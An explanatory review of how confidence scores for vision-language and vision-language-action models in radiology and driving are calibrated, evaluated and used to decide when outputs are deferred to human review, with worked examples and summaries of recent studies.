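# Calibration and failure detection in vision-language models for safety-critical tasks

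## What a confidence score must do, and how it is tested

Vision-language models (VLMs) are machine-learning systems that process images and text together. Depending on its design, a VLM can match a photograph to a caption, answer a written question about an X-ray, or draft a radiology report. A related type, the vision-language-action model (VLA), turns camera images and an instruction into the movements of a robot or car. Hospitals and carmakers now use or test these systems in work where a wrong output can hurt someone.

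Wrong outputs often look just like right ones. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) describes medical VLMs that give fluent, confident and wrong answers, with no internal signal to distinguish them from correct ones. One proposed remedy is a confidence score, a number attached to each output that should reflect how likely it is to be correct. A clinic or a vehicle could then act on high-scoring outputs and pass low-scoring ones to a person. Research on these scores covers calibration, which is how well the scores match how often the model is right, and failure detection, which is judging whether a particular output is likely to be wrong.

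Researchers disagree about how to get a reliable confidence score. Some rescale a trained model's existing scores. Others train a separate detector to catch the model's errors, teach the model itself to express doubt, or set the cut-off with a statistical guarantee. Sceptics reply that all these scores get worse on the inputs where the model is weakest, which is where they are most needed. Much of the disagreement depends on a few measurements that are easy to confuse, and the ranking of two equally accurate models can reverse depending on which measurement a paper reports.

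### Three kinds of model

A contrastive VLM has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in space. Training moves the embeddings of matching images and texts together and pushes mismatched pairs apart. The trained model needs no built-in list of diagnoses. In zero-shot classification, a user writes a caption for each possible diagnosis, and the model picks the one whose embedding is nearest to the image's. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) describes contrastive training as widely used in radiology, across X-ray, CT and MRI, but also documents two training failures that keep these models from benefiting fully from larger collections of scans.

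The clearest current safety-critical example is probably brain imaging. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (2026) describes an encoder trained on head and neck scans from Michigan Medicine, a university health system, and tested zero-shot on one collection of brain MRI and two of head CT. The test was for research and did not affect patient care. The researchers also joined the encoder to a language model so the combined system could write answers. Contrastive encoders are often used this way, as the image-reading part of a larger model.

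That larger model is a generative VLM, which writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its standard test is visual question answering (VQA), in which the model answers a written question about an image, and its most prominent medical use is drafting radiology reports. According to the Mosaic Clinical Technologies press release *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study*, radiologists in the Radiology Partners practice already review, edit and sign drafts from such models under a research protocol. The company says clinically significant errors are no more common in the drafts than in radiologists' own reports. This result is preliminary and comes from the firm that sells the product. Even if it holds up, someone still has to identify the drafts that contain errors.

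A VLA is built from a VLM and outputs movement commands instead of text. The Chinese carmaker XPENG (2026) announced in June that its driver-assistance model VLA 2.0 had entered mass production, and Gasgoo's *XPENG Rolls Out Second-Generation VLA Across Its Lineup* (2026) dates the full rollout of the second-generation system to 22 September. Ordinary people are more likely to have encountered a VLA on the road than either of the other two kinds of model.

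### The gate

In all these settings, the confidence score acts as a gate. The system computes a score $c$ for its output and compares it with a threshold $t$. If $c \ge t$, the output goes through. Otherwise the system defers, handing the case to a person or to a fallback such as a slow stop at the roadside. The share of cases that go through is the coverage, and the error rate among those cases is the risk. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and gives reviewers more work, but should also lower the risk.

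Report drafting does not yet work like this. Where a radiologist approves every draft, coverage is zero, and a score can at most flag doubtful sentences. Drafts may still save time. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), another company announcement, cites a pilot study in which seeing a draft cut reporting time by 49%, with the device still investigational and the radiologist still in charge of every report. A gate becomes useful only once a hospital wants some cases to go through unread or less closely read. In driving, by contrast, nearly every command must go through for the car to move at all, and a deferral may leave the driver only moments to take over.

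### Scores from similarity

For a contrastive model the score comes out of the classification step itself. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025), in *ViLU*, write $z_v$ for the embedding of the image and $z_{t_j}$ for the embedding of caption $j$. Both have length 1, so their product measures how closely they point in the same direction. A softmax, a function that turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, converts the similarities with $K$ candidate captions into probabilities:

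$$p(t_j \mid x) = \frac{\exp(z_v^\top z_{t_j}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\exp(z_v^\top z_{t_k}/\tau)}$$

The model chooses the caption with the highest probability, and that probability is the usual confidence score. The temperature $\tau$, a constant learned during training, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

For example, suppose a head CT has a similarity of 0.28 with "bleeding inside the skull", 0.26 with "a skull fracture" and 0.20 with "a normal scan". With $\tau$ at 0.01, the bleeding caption gets a confidence of 0.88, the fracture caption 0.12 and the normal caption almost 0. Raising $\tau$ to 0.02 changes these to 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so confidence in the same answer for the same scan drops by 16 percentage points.

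Deleting the bleeding caption from the list and returning to $\tau = 0.01$ raises the fracture caption's score from 0.12 to 0.998, because the only other caption left matches the image much less closely. The score therefore measures how much better a caption matches the image than the others on the list do, and it can be close to 1 even when every caption is wrong. Lafon and colleagues argue that the score also becomes less reliable when the categories are fine-grained, and they show an American Eskimo dog that a model labels a Siberian husky with high confidence. They concede that the score is a strong baseline when the model is accurate enough.

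### Scores from token probabilities

A generative model computes a probability for each token it might write next. If its answer consists of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$, the probability of the whole answer, given the image and the question, is

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_T) = \prod_{i=1}^{T} p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1}, \text{image}, \text{question})$$

On multiple-choice questions, the model begins its answer with the letter of an option, and one can read off the probability of that letter directly. Fazla and colleagues measure uncertainty as the negative logarithm of this probability, so a letter with probability 1 has an uncertainty of 0.

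A free-text answer has no single answer letter whose probability can serve as the confidence score, so the score depends on how the token probabilities are combined. If nine tokens in a ten-token sentence each have a probability of 0.99 and the tenth, the word "left" in "left lung", has 0.50, the product is 0.46, the geometric mean, which corrects for length, is 0.92, and the minimum is 0.50. The geometric mean almost completely hides the uncertainty about which lung is meant, which is what matters to a surgeon.

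Token probabilities are also poor at revealing omissions, because they apply only to words the model wrote. A draft report that fails to mention a small nodule contains no token for it, and a high score on the rest of the draft carries little information about the omission. Such omissions are common enough to matter. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* cites an internal validation in which the draft contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed, so the draft also missed more than a third of them.

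The same approach carries over to some robots. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, work with VLAs that express each movement as a handful of discrete tokens. In the simplest design there is one token for each dimension of the action, such as a rotation of the wrist or the closing of the gripper. At time $t$ the model selects the most probable token in each of $D$ dimensions, and the score is the mean of the selected probabilities:

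$$c_t = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}\max_k \, p_{t,k}^{(d)}$$

Here too the mean can mislead. With seven dimensions, six of them at 0.95 and the gripper at 0.40, it comes to 0.87.

The formula also relies on a larger assumption, that token probabilities for the next movement can indicate whether the whole task will succeed, which is what the robot's owner wants to know. Zollo and Zemel acknowledge this openly. They reason that familiar situations tend to produce both confident actions and successful runs, and they test whether confidence matches success instead of assuming it does. They mostly take the score before the first movement, because a warning is most useful early.

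Other VLAs do not produce action tokens, so their confidence score must come from another source. NVIDIA describes one such driving model, Alpamayo 2 Super, in which a 32-billion-parameter part interprets the camera video and a separate 2-billion-parameter part generates the car's path by diffusion, which turns random noise into a trajectory step by step.

### Scores from agreement among samples

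Generative models normally pick their tokens partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers across runs. Agreement among these answers can be used to measure confidence. If $N$ runs give $n_y$ answers of type $y$, the share of each type is $p(y) = n_y/N$, and the largest share serves as the confidence score. Fazla and colleagues call the corresponding uncertainty, $1 - \max_y p(y)$, sample consistency.

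Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers and not only the largest group. One first sorts the answers by meaning, so that differences in wording do not count as disagreement, and then computes

$$SE = -\sum_{y} p(y)\log p(y)$$

Suppose a model is given the same chest X-ray five times and answers "pleural effusion", "fluid in the pleural space", "there is a pleural effusion", "pneumonia" and "no abnormality". The first three mean the same thing, so grouping the answers by meaning gives groups of 3, 1 and 1. Their shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is $-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.2\ln 0.2) \approx 0.95$. Five identical answers would give 0. If the answers were grouped by exact wording instead, all five would count as different and the entropy would be $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$, the maximum for five samples. A 3-2 split has a lower entropy than the 3-1-1 split, 0.67, but sample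 consistency is the same for both because the largest share is 0.6 in each.

Sorting answers by meaning is trivial for multiple-choice questions, since answers with the same option belong together. Another model usually has to sort free-text answers, and it can make mistakes.

The main practical advantage of sampling is that it works on models whose owners do not reveal token probabilities. However, it takes more computing time. Fazla and colleagues generate ten answers per question, which is probably feasible in a hospital but may be too slow for a car in traffic. A model that makes the same mistake on every run also gets a perfect score for agreement. The score depends on the randomness setting too, because with randomness turned off, every model gives the same answer every time.

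Researchers also have models state their confidence in the answer, or train small probes to read it from a model's internal activations.

### Calibration

Whatever its source, a score $C$ between 0 and 1 can agree or fail to agree with reality. Let $Y$ be 1 when the output is correct and 0 when it is wrong. Perfect calibration means

$$P(Y = 1 \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c$$

If a score is calibrated, 90% of the answers scored 0.9 are right. This definition has a serious weakness because it concerns groups of cases. A score can satisfy it without reflecting anything about an individual scan except which group the scan belongs to.

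Since no test set contains many cases with exactly the same score, researchers sort the cases by score and divide them into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the size of the bins:

$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of cases, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in the bin. Zero is the best value. Papers sometimes square the gaps between acc and conf, which gives large gaps more weight.

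The bins can hide errors. For example, a model might give 500 scans a score of 0.81 and get 95% of them right, then give another 500 a score of 0.89 and get 75% right. Every score is off by 0.14, and the higher score goes with the less accurate answers. But in a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the measured ECE is 0. This case is contrived, but it shows why an ECE is hard to interpret without the number and type of bins.

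The Brier score avoids bins altogether. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - y_i)^2$, and lower is better. If the true probability of a correct answer is $p$ and the model reports $c$, the expected penalty works out as

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The term $(c-p)^2$ is zero only when the reported confidence $c$ equals the true probability $p$, so overstating and understating confidence both worsen the expected score. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The other term, $p(1-p)$, remains even when $c = p$ and is large when $p$ is close to 0.5. A good Brier score therefore requires confidence scores that match the true probabilities and are close to 0 or 1. Zollo and Zemel also report the negative log-likelihood, another proper scoring rule, which penalizes confident failures much more heavily.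 Its penalty for a wrong output grows without limit as the confidence approaches 1, while the Brier penalty never exceeds 1.

Some confidence scores are not presented as calibrated. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov et al., 2026) describes a radiology model that shows a confidence label of HIGH, MEDIUM or LOW beside each answer. The label comes from a weighted sum of three signals inside the network, such as how widely its attention spreads over the input. The report calls the result a relative trust indicator, not a calibrated probability, and the model is not cleared for clinical use. However, the underlying score also appears as a figure such as 0.82, which a busy reader will probably take to mean an 82% chance that the answer is correct.

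### Discrimination

A score can also be useful purely as a ranking. Discrimination is the degree to which correct answers score higher than wrong ones, regardless of the scale. The standard measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

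AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving or squaring every score leaves it unchanged, while the ECE may change greatly. Clinical papers often use AUROC to report how well a model's output separates diseased patients from healthy ones. In failure detection, it measures how well the confidence score separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A model can do very well on the clinical measure even when its confidence score is nearly useless for finding its own mistakes.

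### One thousand scans

Two imaginary models show how far calibration and discrimination can come apart. Each reads the same 1,000 scans and gets 800 right.

| | Score | Scans | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Model B | 0.99 | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| Model B | 0.90 | 300 | 135 | 165 |

Model A gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. Since 80% of its answers are right, it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is 0. However, its score cannot show which answers need review. All the scores are tied, so the AUROC is 0.5, and any threshold either lets all 1,000 scans through or stops them all. A hospital could ignore the score and review 300 scans at random, but that would leave about 140 errors among the other 700, the same 20% error rate as before.

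Model B is badly overconfident but ranks its answers well. It assigns a confidence of 0.99 to answers that are correct 95% of the time and 0.90 to answers that are correct 45% of the time, so the ECE is $0.7 \times 0.04 + 0.3 \times 0.45 \approx 0.16$. A random correct answer falls in the high group with probability 665/800 and a random wrong one in the low group with probability 165/200, so the correct answer scores higher in 69% of pairs. The two answers tie in another 28%, and counting half of those ties gives an AUROC of about 0.83. Deferring the 300 low-scoring scans reduces the number of undeferred errors from 200 to 35.

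A hospital choosing between the models by ECE would take Model A. It would make the same choice by Brier score, but only narrowly, since Model A scores 0.160 and Model B 0.169. The formula for the expected penalty explains why the scores are so close. About 0.062 of Model B's score comes from miscalibration, which recalibration could correct without changing the model, and the remaining 0.108 reflects real uncertainty. None of Model A's score comes from miscalibration, so recalibration would not lower it.

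The risk-coverage curve shows what a gate would do at every possible threshold. It plots the error rate among accepted cases (the risk) against the share of cases accepted (the coverage), with cases accepted in order from most to least confident. Model A's curve is flat at 20%. Model B's stays at 5% up to 70% coverage, then climbs to about 14% at 85% coverage and 20% at full coverage. An ideal score would keep the risk at zero up to 80% coverage, because 800 of the 1,000 answers are right.

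Unlike the AUROC, this curve reflects how accurate the model is. Suppose a weaker model got only 500 of the 1,000 scans right, but its score separated right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as Model B's, with the same AUROC of 0.83. Its high-scoring group would hold about 416 right answers and 88 wrong ones, which is a risk of 17%, more than three times Model B's 5%.

Real scores can also do well on one property and badly on the other. Fazla and colleagues tested eight scoring methods on twelve VLMs, using 1,680 multiple-choice questions spread evenly over eight kinds of medical image. The probability of the chosen letter was among the best scores at ranking right answers above wrong ones on eleven of the twelve models, but on several models it was also among the worst calibrated. On MedGemma-4B, a small medical model that answered 37% of the questions correctly, the score's ECE was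 0.56. Molmo-72B closely resembled Model A when scored by average token likelihood, with a fairly low ECE of 0.12 but an AUROC of 0.51, which is close to chance.

Most of the eight methods produce numbers with no natural upper limit, so the researchers had to use the spread of values on a separate set of questions to rescale them to between 0 and 1 before computing an ECE. Part of the reported ECE must come from that conversion. The conversion does not affect the AUROC, because it preserves the order of the cases. The AUROC results were still poor, with no combination of model and method exceeding 0.72. Model B, at 0.83, is therefore an optimistic example.

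### Setting the threshold from costs

Where should the threshold go? C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, gave the classic answer, now known as Chow's rule. Let an error that gets through cost $L$ and a review cost $R$, and assume for the moment that the reviewer is always right. If the output is correct with probability $p$, accepting it costs $(1-p)L$ on average, and deferring it costs $R$. Accepting is the cheaper course when

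$$(1-p)L < R, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > 1 - \frac{R}{L}$$

If an error costs as much as 50 reviews, the threshold is $1 - 1/50 = 0.98$. If it costs as much as 9, the threshold is about 0.89. The formula doesn't depend on the model, so a hospital can set the threshold before buying one. However, the threshold is only correct if $p$ is a true probability.

Model B is overconfident, and relying on its scores turns out worse than reviewing every scan. If an error counts as much as 50 reviews, the threshold is 0.98, so the 700 scans that Model B scores at 0.99 are accepted without review. Only 95% of them are right, which makes the average loss per accepted scan equal to 2.5 reviews, compared with one for reviewing it. Across all 1,000 scans, 35 errors at 50 each plus 300 reviews give a total loss equal to 2,050 reviews, compared with 1,000 for reviewing every scan.

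| Cost of one error | Threshold | Model A | Model B, scores as reported | Model B, scores corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 reviews | 0.89 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 615 |
| 50 reviews | 0.98 | 1,000 | 2,050 | 1,000 |

The corrected scores in the last column, 0.95 and 0.45, match the two groups' actual accuracies. If one error counts as much as 9 reviews, the correction cuts the total loss to about a third. Without it, even the scans scored 0.90 clear the threshold, so all 200 errors go through. The corrected scores lead the gate to accept the 700 scans at 0.95 and defer the rest, which gives a lower loss than Model A can achieve. Calibration makes it possible to set the gate's threshold using only the relative weights of errors and reviews.

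When one error is weighted as equal to 50 reviews, correcting Model B's scores prevents the damage but brings no further benefit. Skipping review would require a group of scans on which the model is right 98% of the time. Its best group reaches only 95%, so every scan should be reviewed. The model's ranking is useful only when an error is weighted at fewer than 20 reviews. The limit here is discrimination, because rescaling the two scores cannot create a group that is right 98% of the time.

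Fazla and colleagues advise choosing a score for its discrimination when it will be used to set a deferral threshold, and for its calibration when clinicians will see it. This seems right in the common case where review capacity is fixed. A department with the staff to review 300 scans a day can send them the 300 with the lowest scores, so only the order of the scores matters. But calibration also matters when the threshold is set by weighing the harm of errors against the burden of review, because the rule then compares the score itself with a number such as 0.98.

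The threshold also assumes a perfect reviewer. If the reviewer gets a share $e$ of the deferred cases wrong, the expected loss from deferral is $R + eL$ and the threshold falls to $1 - R/L - e$. If one error is as bad as 50 reviews and the reviewer errs on 4% of deferred scans, the threshold drops from 0.98 to 0.94, and accepting Model B's 700 better scans becomes the right decision. The value of $e$ for deferred scans is hard to know in advance, since a working gate sends reviewers the difficult ones. Errors also differ in severity. A missed lung collapse can kill within hours, while an overlooked old rib fracture rarely matters, so a single threshold for a whole report is at best a compromise.

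## Rescaling the scores a model already gives

Badly scaled scores can still rank a model's answers well. Model B's overconfident scores did so in the thousand-scan example, and correcting them cut the losses without any retraining. Post-hoc calibration applies this kind of correction to real systems. A hospital, for example, runs the finished model on cases with known answers and fits a function that turns each raw score into a more accurate one.

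*Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA* (Byun, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) recommends rescaling as the minimum for any medical VLM in use. The argument for making it standard is that overconfidence is common, and that rescaling needs few labelled cases, takes almost no computing time and removes most of the calibration error.

### Three ways to fit the correction

Temperature scaling acts inside the softmax. A classifier computes a raw number $z_k$, called a logit, for each candidate answer $k$. The method divides every logit by the same positive constant $T$ before the softmax turns them into probabilities:

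$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

To choose $T$, one runs the model on labelled cases not used in training and takes the value that minimises the negative log-likelihood, which means giving the correct answers as much probability as possible. A $T$ above 1 brings the probabilities closer together and lowers confidence, while a $T$ below 1 raises it. The order of the logits stays the same, so the model picks the same answer. In a contrastive model, where the logits are similarities divided by $\tau$, the method replaces $\tau$ with $\tau T$.

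Suppose Model B answers a yes/no question about each scan. Its confidence scores of 0.99 and 0.90 then correspond to gaps of 4.60 and 2.20 between the two answers' logits. The best temperature for its 1,000 scans is about 2.2, which lowers the scores to 0.89 and 0.73. The true accuracies are 95% and 45%, so the ECE falls only from 0.16 to 0.13. No temperature could bring the lower score down to 0.45, because dividing a positive gap by a positive temperature leaves it positive, which keeps the score above 0.5.

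Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers instead of one. It takes the confidence score $c$ itself and fits a logistic regression that predicts whether the answer is right:

$$g(c) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(ac+b))}$$

Here $a$ sets how steeply the corrected score rises and $b$ shifts the curve sideways. For Model B, the fit gives $a = 34.95$ and $b = -31.65$, which turns 0.99 into 0.95 and 0.90 into 0.45. The match is exact because two parameters can always fit two points. Real models produce many scores, and an S-shaped curve will fit them only roughly. Platt scaling needs no logits, so it also works on a confidence the model writes in its answer.

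Isotonic regression drops the S-shape and assumes only that accuracy never falls as the score rises. It sorts the labelled cases by score and computes the accuracy at each score. Wherever accuracy falls from one score to the next, it merges the two and gives both their joint accuracy, repeating this until no falls remain. Suppose 150 of Model B's weaker answers had scored 0.90, with 75 right, and the other 150 had scored 0.93, with 60 right. Accuracy would fall from 50% to 40%, so isotonic regression would merge the groups and give all 300 answers a score of 0.45. The extra freedom helps when the true curve has an irregular shape, but with few labelled cases the method can fit steps that are only chance variation.

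### CLIP's changing calibration

Temperature scaling became the standard remedy after Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern deep networks tend to be overconfident despite their high accuracy. But in 2021, Minderer and colleagues found that several newer kinds of network were among the best calibrated. They also found that CLIP, OpenAI's contrastive VLM and the starting point for many later models, was well calibrated for its accuracy.

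Later tests of CLIP gave conflicting results. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) reports that CLIP is generally miscalibrated before any adjustment, and corrects this with a single temperature. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that CLIP's zero-shot calibration is almost perfect on photographs of car models.

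The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because CLIP's calibration depends on the version, the images and the captions. The car test used OpenAI's version of CLIP, while the 2023 comparison of prompts and datasets used one trained on different data. *C-TPT* (2024) compares 320 caption templates on eleven datasets and shows that templates with similar accuracy can have quite different calibration errors.

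Adapting the model to a task disturbs its calibration further. In prompt tuning, developers freeze both encoders and use a few labelled images to learn a better caption template, stored as numbers instead of words. In the car test, the standard method, CoOp, stayed well calibrated on the classes it had trained on but became overconfident on new ones. KgCoOp, a variant that constrains the learned prompt, was well calibrated on new classes but underconfident on the old ones. A single temperature cannot correct either model. CoOp, for example, needs a $T$ above 1 for new classes and near 1 for old ones. To choose between the two, a user would have to know which kind of class an image belonged to, and so would already know a good deal about the answer.

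Test-time prompt tuning adjusts the prompt to each incoming image without labels. *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) reports that the original version of this method raises accuracy but leaves calibration error high, and proposes temperature scaling to correct it. However, most post-hoc corrections need labelled cases, so adding one could remove the advantage of tuning without labels.

### Overconfidence in medical question answering

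Generative models have a larger problem, and the best evidence on it comes from Byun and colleagues. They tested eight open models with 2 to 38 billion parameters on 2,012 questions from three public collections of medical images (VQA-RAD, SLAKE and VQA-Med-2019). There were 670 closed (yes/no) questions and 1,342 open ones. For the main comparison, they used the agreement among 20 sampled answers to each question as the confidence score.

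| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| InternVL3-2B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.73 |
| InternVL3-38B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.63 |

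Every model was overconfident, by 0.19 to 0.34, and the gap was wider on open questions than on closed ones. Larger models were not consistently better calibrated. In 15 comparisons between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, the larger one was better calibrated in 8 and worse in 7. The decline in AUROC, shown in the last column, may be more concerning. AUROC falls as the models grow in all three families, which means the larger models' scores were worse at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

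Part of the gap on open questions may come from the grading. A small language model judged whether each open answer matched the reference. A human expert checked 125 of its verdicts and found 19 wrong rejections and 6 wrong acceptances, so measured accuracy is probably a little too low. But the sample contained unusually many disputed cases, and errors on this scale can hardly explain gaps of more than 20 points.

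Changes to the prompt did not help much either. Byun and colleagues tried six ways of asking for a stated confidence, including a warning that the model would be punished for confident errors. Only asking for three guesses with a probability for each helped with any regularity, and it lowered the ECE on open questions only from 0.419 to 0.356. With the sampling method, asking the models to reason step by step made the output 20 to 50 times longer and brought little or no benefit.

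Platt scaling did far better. Averaged over the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it cut the ECE of stated confidence from 0.243 to 0.038 on closed questions and from 0.419 to 0.042 on open ones. Isotonic regression did slightly better, at 0.029 and 0.035.

The improvement looks smaller on the adaptive calibration error, a version of the ECE whose bins all hold the same number of cases. After Platt scaling, this error was still about 0.11 on closed questions and 0.10 on open ones, though much of that may be noise. Five-fold cross-validation leaves about 134 closed questions in each test part. With ten bins, each would hold about 13 questions, and even a perfectly calibrated score would differ from the measured accuracy by about 0.10 on average by chance. The large fall in error is real on both measures, but data sets of this size cannot show whether the corrected scores are accurate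 to within a few points.

### Why the ranking stays the same

Platt scaling left every model's AUROC exactly where it was, and this follows from the definition. Take a right answer with score $c_i$ and a wrong one with score $c_j$, and let $g$ be strictly increasing, as Platt's curve is whenever $a$ is positive. Then

$$c_i > c_j \iff g(c_i) > g(c_j), \qquad c_i = c_j \iff g(c_i) = g(c_j)$$

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling that preserves this order cannot change it. Isotonic regression can turn neighbouring scores into ties, which changed the AUROC by at most about 0.01 in the main comparison.

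The risk-coverage curve stays put for the same reason, so Platt scaling adds nothing where review capacity alone decides how many cases to check.

Rescaling can lower a model's ECE without making its scores any better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On SLAKE's yes/no questions, Qwen3-VL-32B gave the same answer to each question in every run, so every confidence score was 1, but only 80% of the answers were right. Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 0.197 to 0.000 by giving every answer a score of about 0.80. The AUROC stayed at 0.5, so the rescaled scores, like Model A's, were perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which answers to review.

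The proof applies when the same increasing function of the score is used for every case. Temperature scaling does not always meet this condition, because with more than two candidate answers, the corrected confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread. Suppose the top answer on one scan leads each of nine equally likely alternatives by 3 logits, for a confidence of 0.69, and the top answer on another leads its only plausible alternative by 0.75 logits, for a confidence of 0.68. With $T = 2$, the scores become 0.33 and 0.59, and the order reverses. Such reversals can help or hurt, depending on the data.

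Correcting scores separately for each kind of case can also change their order. Qwen3-VL-8B had an average confidence of 0.98 on closed questions and 0.93 on open ones, but it got 77% of the closed questions right and only 53% of the open ones. Fitting a curve to each type would correctly move many open answers down a shared review queue. This takes almost no effort and is probably worth trying before anything more elaborate.

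### Adding a hallucination signal

Byun and colleagues go beyond the limit by adding a second number to the correction. Their hallucination-aware calibration (HAC) is based on the idea that many confident errors are hallucinations, answers that come from language patterns rather than the image. They detect these with VASE, a method by Liao and colleagues (2025). The model answers the question ten times with the original image and ten times with a slightly altered copy that keeps the clinical meaning. VASE groups the answers by meaning, contrasts the two distributions and computes the entropy of the result, where a high value suggests a hallucination.

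The simplest version of HAC is Platt scaling with two inputs, the confidence $c$ and the hallucination score $h$:

$$s(c,h) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(ac+bh+d))}$$

For Qwen3-VL-8B on open questions, the average fitted values were $a = 3.34$, $b = -0.94$ and $d = -2.37$. With these values, an answer with a confidence of 0.95 gets 0.69 if its hallucination score is 0 and 0.47 if the score is 1. An answer with a confidence of 0.70 and a hallucination score of 0 gets 0.49, so it ranks above the more confident answer with a hallucination score of 1, which could not happen with ordinary Platt scaling.

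Across the eight models, HAC raised the AUROC by 5.3 percentage points on average and by 7.3 on open questions. Stated confidence had ranked answers to open questions poorly, and its AUROC on them rose by 10.1 points. Calibration error stayed about as low as with ordinary Platt scaling. Fitting HAC on 10 to 25 labeled cases gave most of the benefit, and using more than 100 to 200 added little.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the model. On open questions, HAC applied to sampled confidence raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.64 to 0.75. LLaVA-NeXT-7B reached 0.725 with HAC, compared with 0.723 from semantic entropy alone, which needs no labelled cases. HAC also needs 20 extra generations per question, though these can run in parallel.

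Results on closed questions were mixed because the hallucination score was only weakly related to whether the answer was right. The researchers replaced it with the difference between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". AUROC rose from 0.64 with VASE to 0.79 for Qwen3-VL-8B, and from 0.68 to 0.74 for InternVL3-8B. This difference measures confidence and does not involve altering the image. The results seem to show that two confidence scores can work better than one on closed questions, and that developers with access to token probabilities should use them.

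### When the cases change

All these headline figures come from corrections fitted and tested on questions from the same three pooled benchmarks. The test questions weren't used for fitting, but many probably concerned the same images, since the English part of SLAKE has 1,061 test questions about only 96 images. The data changes much more when a hospital buys a new scanner or starts receiving patients from another clinic.

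Byun and colleagues fitted HAC on each collection, tested it on the others, and found that the choice of fitting collection made relatively little difference. They report no such test for ordinary Platt scaling, and their averages give some reason to doubt that it would transfer. Qwen3-VL-8B's mean confidence is 0.95 on the open questions in SLAKE and 0.90 on those in VQA-Med-2019, but its accuracy falls from 62% to 41%. A curve fitted on SLAKE would have to turn that 5-point drop in confidence into a 21-point drop in the corrected score. This is unlikely, because confidence was only weakly related to correctness within SLAKE (AUROC 0.61).

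In *MVC-Bench*, the broadest test of such changes, Sharifdeen, Ahamed and colleagues (2026) ran 1,638 experiments with eight pretrained contrastive models on retinal photographs, tissue slides and chest X-rays. They adapted each model by prompt tuning and compared six corrections with no correction. Temperature scaling was the only standard post-hoc method of the six. Most of the others change the training, for example by using softened labels. The researchers then tested the resulting models on data sets from other sources.

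Calibration was much worse on the new data sets. Without correction, the average ECE over the 12 combinations of backbone and imaging type rose from 0.067 on the original data sets to 0.195 on the new ones. Going by the paper's paired comparisons, temperature scaling raised the average ECE by about 0.014 on the original data and made practically no difference on the new data.

This differs sharply from the medical VQA results, and the difference in initial calibration probably explains much of the contrast. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.24 to 0.42 before correction, so nearly any sensible curve would help. Most of the prompt-tuned models were already below 0.08, where a slightly wrong temperature can easily make calibration worse.

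The evidence against temperature scaling is also weaker than it appears. Some values in the paper's tables repeat exactly across different backbones, which looks like a copying error. For MedCLIP on chest X-rays, temperature scaling has a reported ECE of 0.239 but an adaptive calibration error of 0.032, which are hard to reconcile.

The correction that works best on a hospital's own data may not be the best one when conditions change. Sharifdeen and colleagues ranked seven methods on the original data and again on each new data set, then measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. Over 30 such tests, the mean was −0.06, and none showed a significant positive correlation. With only seven methods, a correlation has to be very high to be significant, and several of the methods were nearly tied on the original data. Even so, a mean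 this close to zero means that the original ranking was almost no guide to the new one. Rankings were somewhat more consistent on other calibration measures, mainly between similar retinal data sets.

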